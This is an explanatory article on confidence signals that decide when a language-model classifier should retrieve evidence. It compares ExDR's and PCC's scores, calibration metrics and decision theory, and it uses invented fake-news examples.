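# Label-Level and Explanation-Level Confidence Signals for Deciding When a Classifier Should Retrieve Evidence

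## How a language model classifies, explains and retrieves

A text classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam. A large language model, which is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word, can do this from a written instruction alone. It then relies on what it learned in training, which may be out of date or may not cover the input. In retrieval-augmented classification, the system first searches an outside collection for relevant material and adds what it finds to the model's input.

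Searching for every input is wasteful and sometimes makes the result worse, so some systems search only when the model appears unsure. *ExDR* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one that detects fake news by labeling social media posts, each an image with some text, as Real or Fake. The system uses three numbers to decide whether to search: one from the probabilities of the labels, one from the other words the model nearly wrote in place of the label, and one from the explanation the model generates.

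An example of such a post is a photograph of a flooded railway station with the caption "Central Station this morning". The photograph is genuine but four years old, so the correct label is Fake. The probabilities given below for this post are invented.

### Reading a label from next-token probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The system picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, show how to use these probabilities for classification. They give the model the words "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. The more probable word is the label.

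The prompt that Ding and colleagues use asks for a reply that begins either "The pair is fake because" or "The pair is real because" and goes on to give the reasoning. The slot after "The pair is" is the label position. For the flooded station, the model might produce these probabilities there:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| real | 0.52 |
| fake | 0.31 |
| genuine | 0.06 |
| false | 0.04 |
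| all others together | 0.07 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it wrongly writes "real". The written label doesn't show how close the decision was, but the model has already computed the probabilities that do.

A prompted model's outputs do not map directly to class probabilities, as Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) point out in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*. A purpose-built classifier gives one probability per class, and these sum to one. Here the probabilities of "real" and "fake" sum to 0.83, and part of the remainder is on words that mean the same as one of the labels. The simplest confidence score is the probability of the label token, 0.52. This and other scores computed from token probabilities require access to those probabilities, which some commercial services do not return. A user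 of such a service can ask the model to state its confidence in words or digits, or can run it several times and count how often it gives the same label.

### Label first or explanation first

Many systems also prompt the model for an explanation, either before or after the label. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, call these two orders explain-then-predict and predict-then-explain. Other papers use "chain-of-thought" in different ways. *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term only for prompts where the justification comes before the classification, while Ding and colleagues use it for a template that puts the label first.

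The order matters because each token depends only on the text before it. Write *x* for the post, *y* for the label and *r* for the explanation. With the label first, the probability of the whole reply splits into

P(y, r | x) = P(y | x) × P(r | x, y)

and with the explanation first into

P(r, y | x) = P(r | x) × P(y | x, r).

In the first line, the label's probability contains no *r*. The model outputs "real" before any of the explanation, so the explanation can't have influenced the label. Ye and Durrett make the same point about greedy decoding, but they add that worked examples with explanations in the prompt do affect the label.

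When a model writes the label first, the explanation depends on it. After writing "The pair is real because", the model has to finish the sentence, perhaps with "the image shows a flooded station and the text describes the same place". This is fluent and fits the label, but it doesn't address the date of the photograph. Ye and Durrett measured how often the explanation supported the label on a synthetic reading task, using InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. With the label first, the label was right in 54.8% of cases, but the explanation supported it in 95.2%. With the explanation first, accuracy was similar (58.4%), but the explanation supported the label in only 64.8%. A model will usually justify a label it has already written, whether or not the label is right, which is a reason to doubt that a confident-sounding explanation is strong evidence for the label.

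In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) had a commercial model justify labels supplied in advance, and found that its justifications for wrong labels were redundant and incoherent. If wrong labels are harder to justify, that difficulty might affect the probabilities of the explanation's tokens. An explanation-level confidence signal is useful only if this happens often enough.

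When the model writes its explanation before the label, the explanation largely settles the label, which changes what the label-level signal means. Once the model has written that the photograph looks four years old, a high probability for "fake" may mostly reflect agreement with that sentence.

The order of the label and explanation has a smaller and less consistent effect on accuracy. In *Improving Large Language Model Confidence Estimates using Extractive Rationales for Classification*, dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson (2025) used several models to sort 3,000 disaster tweets into five categories. GPT-4o was right on 91.1% with no explanation, 91.6% with the explanation first and 92.2% with the label first. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025), changing the order significantly affected GPT-4's accuracy on three datasets, mostly in favour of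 label first, but made no significant difference to Gemini-1.5's. Model size also seems to matter. In experiments by Shi, Bian and colleagues, reasoning before the label reduced accuracy in smaller models and improved it in larger ones. They did not test accuracy when the explanation follows the label, reasoning that the label comes first there, just as it does when the model writes only a label.

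### Adding evidence and predicting again

Retrieval matches a query to items in a store. The query might be the text of the post or a description of its image. The store holds either passages, such as encyclopedia paragraphs, or labeled examples. The survey *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts text search into three families. Lexical search matches words that the query and document share. Semantic search converts both into lists of numbers and looks for documents whose numbers are close to the query's. Commercial web search can find material from the same day.

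Ding and colleagues store the 3,532 training posts of AMG, a fake-news dataset. Each post has a label and an explanation that GPT-4o wrote. When their system retrieves, it picks two stored posts meant to contrast with each other and places them in the prompt before the new post. The model then predicts the label again. For the flooded station, a stored post about an old storm photograph passed off as new might shift the probabilities to 0.81 for "fake" and 0.12 for "real", which would change the label.

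A passage can supply the missing fact, for instance that Central Station flooded four years ago. A labelled example usually can't, but it shows a similar deception, and the model has to detect the resemblance itself.

A static system goes through these steps for every input. A dynamic system uses a rule, called a trigger or gate, to decide whether to retrieve based on the first prediction. Usually, the system retrieves when confidence falls below a threshold.

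### Reasons to hold back

Retrieved text costs money because the model has to process it, and it also adds delay. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, timed Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and estimated its delays on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Answering from memory took 107 milliseconds on average, fetching and reading one Wikipedia passage took 132, and five passages took 201. A trigger needs the model's own answer before it can judge confidence, so a question that goes on to five passages takes roughly 300 milliseconds in total. Whether a trigger saves any time therefore depends on how often it skips retrieval.

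Retrieved evidence can also mislead a model, because a search returns the most similar items in the store, which may not be relevant. When Ding and colleagues retrieved evidence by text similarity for every AMG test post, the accuracy of one untuned model, InternVL2.5-8B, fell from 60.4% to 52.4%. With the same store and search method, the accuracy of another model, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, rose from 59.1% to 65.9%. Whether evidence helps therefore depends on the model as well as the evidence.

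### Measuring whether a signal finds errors

The base error rate is the share of all inputs that the model gets wrong without retrieval. On AMG, untuned InternVL2.5-8B has a base error rate of 0.396, which drops to 0.155 after fine-tuning (further training on the task). This rate is the baseline for judging any trigger. If the model mislabels 40% of the posts that a trigger flags and the base error rate is also 40%, the trigger is no better at finding errors than picking posts at random.

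Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy. If a calibrated model gives 0.9 to a hundred posts, about ninety of those labels are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

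ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where *n_b* is the number of predictions in bin *b* and *n* is the total. Suppose a signal gives 0.9 to five posts, four of them labelled correctly, and 0.6 to five others, two of them labelled correctly. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, each bin holds half the posts, and the ECE is 0.15.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The same ten posts have six correct labels and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs of a correct and a wrong label. The correct label scores higher in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong label scores higher in 2. The AUROC is therefore (12 + 5) / 24, or 0.71.

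The two measures can come apart completely. Here are three signals on ten posts, six labelled correctly and four wrongly:

| Signal | Scores on the 6 correct | Scores on the 4 wrong | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | four at 0.9, two at 0.6 | one at 0.9, three at 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Constant | all 0.6 | all 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Overconfident | all 0.99 | all 0.95 | 0.39 | 1 |

The constant signal is perfectly calibrated, because it assigns 0.6 to every label and 60% of the labels are right, but it is useless as a trigger, since any threshold retrieves for every post or for none. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a constant predictor can be calibrated without distinguishing right predictions from wrong ones. The overconfident signal is badly calibrated, because it assigns 0.95 to labels that are all wrong, yet a threshold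 of 0.97 picks out exactly the four errors.

Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. The 0.39 in the table (0.386 before rounding) comes from giving each score its own bin. Ten equal-width bins would put 0.95 and 0.99 together and yield 0.374. The difference is small here, but Lin and colleagues note that binning choices can change which of several methods ranks best.

Real measurements also show that one confidence score can have a better AUROC but a worse ECE than another. Merdjanovska and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B, a larger relative of Qwen3-8B, on four classification datasets. The probability of the label token had an average AUROC of 0.623 and an ECE of 0.283. Random numbers used as confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.482, about chance, but a lower, and therefore better, ECE of 0.223.

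When a trigger compares a confidence score with a tuned threshold, only the order of the scores matters. Dong and colleagues recalibrated their scores with an order-preserving method. The ECE fell sharply, but the retrieval decisions stayed identical in all 50 combinations of setting and signal that they checked. Calibration does matter if the rule uses the score as a probability and weighs it against a fixed cost.

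### Measuring whether retrieval repairs them

A rescue is a wrong answer that retrieval makes right. A harm is a right answer that retrieval makes wrong. Dong and colleagues express both as shares of all inputs, which makes the arithmetic simple:

accuracy with retrieval = accuracy without it + rescue rate − harm rate

Suppose the model labels 100 posts and gets 60 right. Retrieving evidence for every post corrects 15 of the 40 errors but makes 9 of the 60 correct labels wrong. As fractions of the 100 posts, the rescue rate is 0.15 and the harm rate is 0.09, so accuracy rises from 60% to 66%. With only two labels, every change of label either corrects an error or creates one. In open question answering, a wrong answer can also change to a different wrong answer, which doesn't affect accuracy.

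Retrieval can change many answers while barely changing overall accuracy. On TriviaQA, five Wikipedia passages raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy only from 54.1% to 55.5%, because they corrected its answers to 14.7% of all questions but made correct answers wrong on 13.2%. When the passages came from small pools that usually contained the answer, these figures were 33.7% and 3.7%, and accuracy reached 84.1%. Qwen3-32B answered more questions correctly without retrieval, so it had more correct answers to lose, and five Wikipedia passages lowered its accuracy from 68.2% to 61.6%.

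An evaluation of a confidence trigger therefore has to check both whether the signal finds errors and whether retrieval repairs them, because a signal can find errors that retrieval doesn't fix. Suppose a trigger flags 20 of the 100 posts in the earlier example, 14 of which the model classified wrongly. Their error rate is 70%, compared with 40% for all 100 posts, so the signal finds errors. But if retrieval rescues only 2 of the 14 and harms 2 of the other 6, the net gain is zero. Picking 20 posts at random would be expected to give 3 rescues and 1.8 harms, a net gain of 1.2 posts. A trigger can do worse than random selection when the posts with the lowest confidence are also the ones for which the store holds nothing useful.

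## How the confidence signals are computed

Ding and colleagues' fake-news detection system, ExDR, computes its three confidence signals from a single reply. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) describes PCC, a method that labels text claims True or False. PCC computes two numbers, one of which requires the model to argue both for and against the claim.

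A second invented post will do for all the calculations. It shows a crowd holding signs, with the caption "Protest in Madrid today". The model replies "The pair is fake because the signs look Portuguese". These were its ten most probable tokens at the label position:

| Candidate token | Probability | Supports |
|---|---|---|
| fake | 0.55 | Fake |
| real | 0.30 | Real |
| false | 0.05 | Fake |
| true | 0.03 | Real |
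| genuine | 0.02 | Real |
| mis | 0.01 | Fake |
| un | 0.01 | Fake |
| authentic | 0.01 | Real |
| likely | 0.01 | Real |
| accurate | 0.01 | Real |

The tokens "mis" and "un" are pieces of words such as "misleading" and "untrue". The ten candidates' probabilities sum to 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

The label token's probability is 0.55. If a label takes several tokens, Merdjanovska and colleagues average the tokens' log-probabilities so that labels don't score lower just because they are long.

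### ExDR's label-level score

Ding and colleagues use the probabilities of both label words:

τ_label = |(log p_real − log p_fake) / (log p_real + log p_fake)|

For the Madrid post, log 0.30 is −1.204 and log 0.55 is −0.598. Their difference is −0.606 and their sum is −1.802, so the score, the absolute value of the ratio, is 0.34. The score is 0 when the two words are equally probable and approaches 1 as either approaches certainty. Taking the absolute value makes it the same whichever label is more probable.

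The paper calls this quantity "label-level uncertainty", which is misleading because a higher value means the model is more certain. The paper's rule retrieves evidence for posts with low values, where the model is less certain.

Suppose "real" and "fake" share all the probability. A split of 0.6 and 0.4 then scores 0.28, a split of 0.7 and 0.3 scores 0.54, and a split of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.91. The score always rises with the probability of the more likely label, so both rank posts in the same order. A trigger with a tuned threshold would therefore make the same decisions with either.

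The two differ when other words take some of the probability. The numerator is the logarithm of the odds between the labels, which is a sensible measure. But the denominator grows as both probabilities shrink, which lowers the score even if the odds stay the same. For example, the odds are ten to one whether the label probabilities are 0.9 and 0.09 or 0.01 and 0.001, but the score is 0.92 in the first case and 0.20 in the second.

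This can reverse the order of two posts. A post at 0.7 against 0.3 scores 0.54, and a post at 0.05 against 0.005 scores 0.28. With a threshold of 0.4, the system would search for the post with ten-to-one odds but not for the one with odds of about two to one.

The score can be low even when the model is nearly certain. If the model puts 0.95 on "genuine", 0.01 on "real" and 0.001 on "fake", the score is only 0.20. How often this happens depends on how reliably the prompt makes the model begin with one of the two label words. The low score may still be informative, because a model that gives the two expected words only 1% between them has departed from the requested format, and it may do that more often on difficult posts.

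### Token support

ExDR's second number covers the words that the first one leaves out. It takes the K most probable tokens at the label position and counts how many of them agree in meaning with the predicted label:

τ_tok = N_sup / K

Ding and colleagues set K to 10. For the Madrid post, "fake", "false", "mis" and "un" support the label, so token support is 4/10, or 0.4. They add this signal because the label probabilities alone may be overconfident.

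The system first looks up each token in two word lists to decide which label it supports. The list for Real contains "real", "true", "genuine", "authentic", "accurate", "legitimate", "legit", "realistic", "plausible", "consistent", "fact", "likely" and "related". The list for Fake contains "fake", "false", "fictional", "fraud", "inconsistent", "unrelated", "missing", and the word pieces "fabric", "fict", "un" and "mis".

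If a token is on neither list, the system compares its meaning with the entries on both. For the token "staged", it forms the sentence "This post is staged." and converts it into a list of numbers with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that gives sentences of similar meaning similar numbers. It does the same for one reference sentence per list entry, following the pattern of "The post is genuine and factually correct." for Real and "The post is false and contains misinformation." for Fake. It then averages the similarity between the token's sentence and each group of reference sentences, and assigns the token to the group with the higher average.

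There is no neutral group, so every token counts as Real or Fake, even a candidate such as "a", which yields the meaningless "This post is a." The lists can also put a token in the wrong group. For example, "likely" counts as Real even though the model may be about to write "likely fake", and "un" counts as Fake even though it could be the start of "unedited".

The count also ignores how probable each candidate is. In the Madrid example, Fake has 62% of the probability but only 40% of the candidates. In an extreme case, "fake" has a probability of 0.991 and nine words on the Real list have 0.001 each. The model is practically certain, but token support is 0.1, which is the lowest possible value because the predicted label always counts as supporting itself. With ten candidates, token support can take only ten values, from 0.1 to 1, so changing the threshold moves whole groups of posts at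 once.

### Sentence-level confidence

ExDR's third number comes from the explanation. If the explanation has *n* tokens, and P(t_i) is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th token when it wrote it, then

τ_sent = exp((1/n) × Σ log P(t_i))

Explanation-level confidence is the geometric mean of the explanation's token probabilities. Suppose each word of "the signs look Portuguese" is one token, and the probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9. Their product is 0.324, and its fourth root is 0.75. Perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text, is one divided by this figure, or about 1.33. Taking the mean keeps long explanations from scoring lower just because they have more tokens.

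The lowest probability in the example belongs to "look". The model could have written "are" or "seem" instead without changing the argument. "Portuguese", the word on which the argument depends, has a probability of 0.9. The formula doesn't distinguish doubt about the facts from a free choice of wording. Even when the model's confidence in the facts is high, a point that can be phrased in several good ways will score lower than one with a single stock phrase.

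A single doubtful word also lowers sentence-level confidence less in a longer explanation. Suppose that every token has a probability of 0.95 except for one, perhaps a place name, which has 0.01. Sentence-level confidence is then 0.60 for an explanation of 10 tokens and 0.87 for one of 50, so a trigger that retrieves evidence when confidence falls below 0.8 would do so only for the shorter explanation.

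Because ExDR's label comes first, τ_sent measures how probable the explanation's words are after "The pair is fake because", not how probable "fake" was. To compare the two labels this way, ExDR would also have to generate an explanation after "The pair is real because" and compare the scores, which it does not do. PCC has the model explain both sides, but it compares what the explanations state, not how probable their words are.

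### PCC's internal certainty

PCC's first signal is a label-level score that adds up synonyms before comparing the labels. Wang and colleagues define two sets of tokens, one for words that indicate True and one for words that indicate False. Let p_T and p_F be the total probability of each set. Internal certainty is then

τ(c) = 1, if the two most probable tokens belong to the same set
τ(c) = |p_T − p_F|, otherwise

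PCC works only on text, so applying it to the Madrid post is just an illustration, with Real standing for True and Fake for False. If one set holds only "real" and "true" and the other only "fake" and "false", their totals are 0.33 and 0.60. The two most probable tokens, "fake" and "real", are in different sets, so the certainty is 0.60 − 0.33 = 0.27. If the sets hold all ten candidates, the totals are 0.38 and 0.62, and the certainty is 0.24. The certainty depends on the word sets, but less than token support does, because a rare word adds only its own small probability.

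Summing in this way avoids the main fault of ExDR's score, because a model that assigns 0.95 probability to "genuine" gets a high certainty as long as "genuine" is in the set.

The first line of the formula is harder to defend. Wang and colleagues reason that a model is decisive when its two leading tokens agree. But two leading tokens can agree while the totals are almost level. Many vocabularies have separate tokens for "True" and "true", so this is easy to construct:

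| | True | true | False | false | Totals | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim A | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.51 against 0.47 | 1 |
| Claim B | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.50 against 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Claim C | 0.97 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.975 against 0.021 | 0.95 |

The probabilities for claims A and B differ by 0.01 on two tokens, but the certainty falls from 1 for A to 0.02 for B. Claim C also scores lower than claim A, even though the model overwhelmingly favors one label for C and is split almost evenly on A.

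The certainty can even be 1 for the label with less total probability. Suppose "True" and "true" have probabilities of 0.24 and 0.23, while three words for False have 0.18, 0.17 and 0.16. False has the higher total, 0.51 to 0.47, but the certainty is 1 for True because the two most probable tokens both mean True. Dropping the first line of the formula and always using |p_T − p_F| would remove both problems.

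The prompt for this signal tells the model to think step by step but return only the label's name. Unless the model reasons separately before it replies, it cannot work through any steps before giving the label, so the signal measures its certainty about a label given without an explanation.

### Reasoning consistency

PCC's second signal measures whether the model's account of the facts changes with what it is told to assume. The model writes *m* explanations assuming that the claim is true and *m* more assuming that it is false. A separate natural language inference (NLI) model then compares every explanation from one group with every explanation from the other. For each pair, it estimates the probability that the second text follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

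Write φ(u, v) for the probability that text *v* contradicts text *u*, r⁺ for explanations that assume the claim is true and r⁻ for those that assume it is false. NLI models can give different results when the texts swap places, so PCC runs each pair in both orders and averages:

γ(c) = 1 − (1/m²) × Σ_i Σ_j [φ(r_i⁺, r_j⁻) + φ(r_j⁻, r_i⁺)] / 2

Here is the Madrid post with two explanations on each side and invented contradiction probabilities, already averaged over the two orders:

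| Assuming Real | Assuming Fake | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| The signs are in Spanish. | The signs are in Portuguese. | 0.90 |
| The signs are in Spanish. | The building behind is in Lisbon. | 0.20 |
| Protests are common in Madrid. | The signs are in Portuguese. | 0.05 |
| Protests are common in Madrid. | The building behind is in Lisbon. | 0.05 |

The mean is 0.30, so reasoning consistency is 0.70. The model has described the same signs as Spanish and as Portuguese. This contradiction should be alarming, but the three other pairs are about different things and reduce its effect on the mean. With only the first explanation on each side, the consistency would have been 0.10.

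Wang and colleagues illustrate the idea with the false claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A model that has learned the correct answer names Canberra even when told to assume that the claim is true, so its explanations agree under both assumptions and its consistency is high. But a model that has learned the answer just as well will contradict itself and score low if it follows the instruction and argues for Sydney. The signal therefore depends partly on how readily a model follows instructions, and thresholds may not carry over from one model to another. A model that has firmly learned a false answer will repeat it under both assumptions and also score high.

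Hedging causes a different problem, and the paper's example of it doesn't match the formula. In the example, an uncertain model writes "Sydney is often mistaken for the capital due to its prominence" under one assumption and "Canberra is the capital, though Sydney is culturally significant" under the other. Wang and colleagues say that these lack clear logical opposition and that consistency is therefore weaker. But the formula subtracts only contradiction. The two sentences can both be true, so an NLI model should find little contradiction between them, and the consistency should be high.

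Elsewhere in the same paper, the description matches the formula. Wang and colleagues write that when certainty is low and consistency is high, the explanations tend to be neutral toward each other, which they take as a sign that the model lacks the facts. A high consistency value can therefore mean that the model gave the same correct fact twice or that it wrote two remarks too vague to contradict each other. A score that measured agreement, using the NLI model's probability that one explanation follows from the other, would distinguish these cases.

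PCC also combines its two signals harmonically into one score. The ordinary harmonic mean of 0.27 and 0.70 is 0.39, which is closer to the lower value than their average, 0.49. PCC first converts the certainty margin into a probability with a logistic function, but the paper doesn't give the formula, so readers can't reproduce the exact score. Wang and colleagues use the combined score to measure calibration and the two separate signals to decide when to retrieve.

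### Asking the model, and asking it again

Verbalized confidence is read directly from the model's response. Merdjanovska and colleagues prompt the model for a label and a number from 0 to 100, with no explanation. In a variant, the model gives its two best guesses with a probability for each, and the confidence is the probability of the better guess. Wang and colleagues ask for step-by-step reasoning, then an answer with a confidence between 0 and 1. They measure internal certainty in a separate condition where the model returns only a label, so the two figures may not refer to the same answer.

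Models favour a few round figures when they state their confidence as a number, which leaves few useful thresholds. Merdjanovska and colleagues get a finer scale from the probabilities of the digits. Suppose the model writes 95. For the first digit it gave 0.7 to "9" and 0.3 to "8", and for the second it gave 0.8 to "5" and 0.2 to "0". The expected first digit is 8.7 and the expected second digit is 4, so the refined confidence is 10 × 8.7 + 4 = 91. This treats the two digits as independent, which isn't quite right because the model chooses the second digit after seeing the first. The exact calculation would need an extra run for each possible first digit.

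Sampling agreement is the share of repeated runs that return the most common label. Merdjanovska and colleagues use four runs at temperature 1.0, where the model draws each token at random according to its probability. With two labels, agreement can only be 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

Four runs give only a rough estimate. In the Madrid example, tokens that support Fake have a total probability of 0.62. If each run draws its label from these ten candidates, there is a 33% chance of a two-two tie, a 50% chance of a three-one split, and a 17% chance that all four runs agree even though the model's probability is split between the labels.

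When the model gives the label before the explanation, repeated sampling only estimates label probabilities that the model has already computed, so it adds information only if the service hides them. Sampling also adds information when the explanation comes first, because each run can reach its label through different reasoning.

### Extra computation and access to probabilities

| Signal | Work beyond a reply with just a label | Needs token probabilities |
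|---|---|---|
| Label probability | None | Yes |
| ExDR's label-level score | None | Yes |
| Token support | Small sentence model for unlisted words | Needs the top ten tokens |
| Sentence-level confidence | One explanation | Yes |
| Internal certainty | None | Yes |
| Reasoning consistency | 2*m* explanations and 2*m*² runs of the NLI model | No |
| Verbalized confidence | A few more tokens | Only to weight the digits |
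| Sampling agreement | One further reply per extra run | No |

Merdjanovska and colleagues counted the input and output tokens that some of these signals require on Qwen3-32B. Verbalized confidence used 1.7 times as many tokens as a reply containing only the label, with or without weighting the digits. Sampling four labels used 4.0 times as many, and averaging four verbalized figures used 6.8 times as many.

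ExDR's explanation is longer than a label, but the system uses it to build the search query as well as to decide whether to search. Reasoning consistency takes the most computation. With five explanations on each side, the language model generates ten explanations and the NLI model runs 50 times. In a system that searches as fast as the one Dong and colleagues timed, computing reasoning consistency would take longer than the search it might avoid. It could still be worthwhile where searches are slow or charged for, or where retrieved text often misleads the model.

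Access to probabilities is a harder limit. Ding and colleagues tested only models with downloadable weights, which give the user every probability. The newest commercial models mostly don't provide this access. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log-probabilities only if they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. Anthropic's interface for calling Claude from software written for OpenAI's models ignores requests for log-probabilities and always returns that field empty, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*.

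Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced that Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, would return probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives. Wang and colleagues used this feature to compute internal certainty for Gemini 2.5. A developer, J_Kvt, later reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that the feature still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but not on the newer models. According to the reply on Google's forum, this is intended, and 3.X models no longer return these probabilities.

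On such models, none of ExDR's three signals is available, and of PCC's two only reasoning consistency is.

### ExDR retrieves only when all three scores are low

ExDR gives each of its signals a threshold and retrieves if

τ_label < θ_label and τ_tok < θ_tok and τ_sent < θ_sent.

The Madrid post scores 0.34, 0.4 and 0.75. Each score is below its invented threshold (0.5, 0.6 and 0.8), so the system searches for evidence. It searches at most once.

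If "look" had a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5, sentence-level confidence would rise to 0.87, above its threshold, and the system would keep its first label even though the label probabilities had not changed. Any one of the three signals can prevent retrieval in this way. The explanation signal is the most worrying, given what Ye and Durrett found about explanations that follow the label, because a fluent justification of a wrong label would be enough to prevent the search that might correct it.

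Requiring all three signals to be low is meant to avoid needless searches. How many it avoids depends on how closely the signals are correlated. If each signal is below its threshold for half of the posts, all three are low for one post in eight when the signals are independent, and for half of the posts when they always rise and fall together. In the second case, two of the signals are redundant.

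These figures hold the thresholds fixed, but Ding and colleagues choose them by searching for the combination with the best final accuracy on a separate set of posts. The search can nearly remove a signal's influence by setting its threshold so high that almost every post falls below it. It can also offset a stricter rule with looser thresholds. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B retrieved for 67.4% of AMG posts whether the rule required one low score or all three.

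### PCC chooses among four actions

PCC retrieves if either of its signals is low, and the combination determines how it searches. Its two thresholds, α for certainty and β for consistency, divide all claims into four quadrants:

| Certainty | Consistency | Wang and colleagues' reading | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model knows the answer | Answer without retrieval |
| High | Low | Overconfident and possibly invented | Search on the point where the explanations conflict most |
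| Low | High | The model lacks a fact | Ask the model what is missing, and search for that |
| Low | Low | High risk | Deep search, with repeated rounds of querying and reading |

When certainty is high and consistency is low, the system finds the explanations that contradict each other most and has the language model write a search query to settle the conflict. In the Madrid example, the query would be about the language on the signs. When certainty is low and consistency is high, the system tells the model that both sides seemed coherent and has it write a query to resolve the doubt. In deep search, an agent writes queries about the claim, reads the results and decides whether it needs more.

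Wang and colleagues set α and β from the distribution of the scores. With both at 0.5, the Madrid post has a certainty of 0.27 and a consistency of 0.70, so the system would ask the model what is missing. With only the first explanation on each side, the post's consistency is 0.10, so the system would use deep search instead. The number of explanations can therefore change the action for the same model and claim.

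ExDR and PCC handle disagreement between signals in opposite ways. If the label probabilities are close but the explanation is fluent, ExDR may keep the label without searching for evidence. In PCC, low certainty is enough to start a search, whatever the explanation. PCC is therefore less likely to miss an error that only one signal detects, but it searches more often.

The protection fails when both of PCC's formulas give misleading scores on the same claim. Suppose the model is split 0.51 to 0.47, its two leading tokens are "True" and "true", and its explanations on both sides are too vague to contradict each other. Certainty is then 1 and consistency is close to 1, so the system answers from memory even though the model is highly uncertain about the claim.

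## Theory of when a confidence threshold should trigger retrieval

Chow's rule (1970) specifies when a classifier should reject an input, meaning that it gives no label and leaves the case to someone else. Suppose a wrong label has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of *c*. If the most likely label is correct with probability *p*, giving it has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, so the classifier should reject whenever 1 − *p* is greater than *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example of two classes and a rejection loss of 0.2. The classifier then gives a label if one class has a probability above 0.8, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96, and rejects otherwise.

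A retrieval trigger resembles Chow's rule, with a search in place of the rejection. Chow's rule assigns the same loss to every rejected input, which makes sense if whoever takes over always finds the right label, but a search may not lead to the right label.

### The value of looking something up

Howard's theory of the value of information (1966) covers evidence that may or may not help. The value of a piece of evidence is the expected result of deciding after seeing it, minus the expected result of deciding without it.

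In the Madrid example, the tokens that support Fake had a total probability of 0.62. If this is also the true chance that the post is fake, answering now is right 62% of the time. Suppose a search has a 50% chance of finding a report that settles the matter and otherwise finds nothing. The expected accuracy after searching is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.81. Searching raises expected accuracy by 0.19, so the system should search if that gain outweighs the time and resources the search takes.

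Now suppose the search can only find weak hints, which move the probability of Fake to 0.55 or 0.69 with equal chance. Evidence has value only if it might change the label. Here the label is Fake in both cases, so the search has no value, even though the model was exactly as uncertain beforehand as in the previous example.

In this theory, free evidence never hurts on average. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) finds a forerunner of the proof in a 1931 article by Hosiasson. Language models aren't coherent in this sense. Giving Qwen3-32B five Wikipedia passages lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA by 6.6 points. An ideal reasoner would have given unreliable passages little weight, but the model gave up correct answers because of them. The expected gain from retrieval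 can therefore be negative even when retrieval is free.

### Chance of error and expected gain

The same problem arises when a cheap classifier can pass an input on to a more expensive one. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved that with two fixed classifiers, the best rule is to pass on input *x* when

P(second is correct | x) − P(first is correct | x) > c

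where *c* is the cost of using the second classifier. The proof assumes nothing about how either classifier was trained or how accurate it is. The second classifier can therefore be the same language model with retrieved evidence in its prompt, provided that the store, the search method and the prompt stay fixed. The constant cost carries over less neatly, since long passages cost more to process than short ones.

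Write *e* for the chance that the first label is wrong, *r* for the chance that retrieval corrects a wrong label, and *s* for the chance that it spoils a correct one. The expected gain from retrieval is

g = e × r − (1 − e) × s

Chow's rule is the special case where *r* is 1 and *s* is 0, so the gain equals the chance of error, *e*. If *r* and *s* have other values that are the same for every input, the gain still rises with *e*, so a threshold on *e* is still the best rule. The system should then retrieve when *e* exceeds (*s* + *c*) / (*r* + *s*).

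The trouble starts when *r* and *s* differ between inputs, as in these two invented posts:

| Post | *e* | *r* | *s* | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private photograph, vague caption | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Widely reported flood | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.205 |

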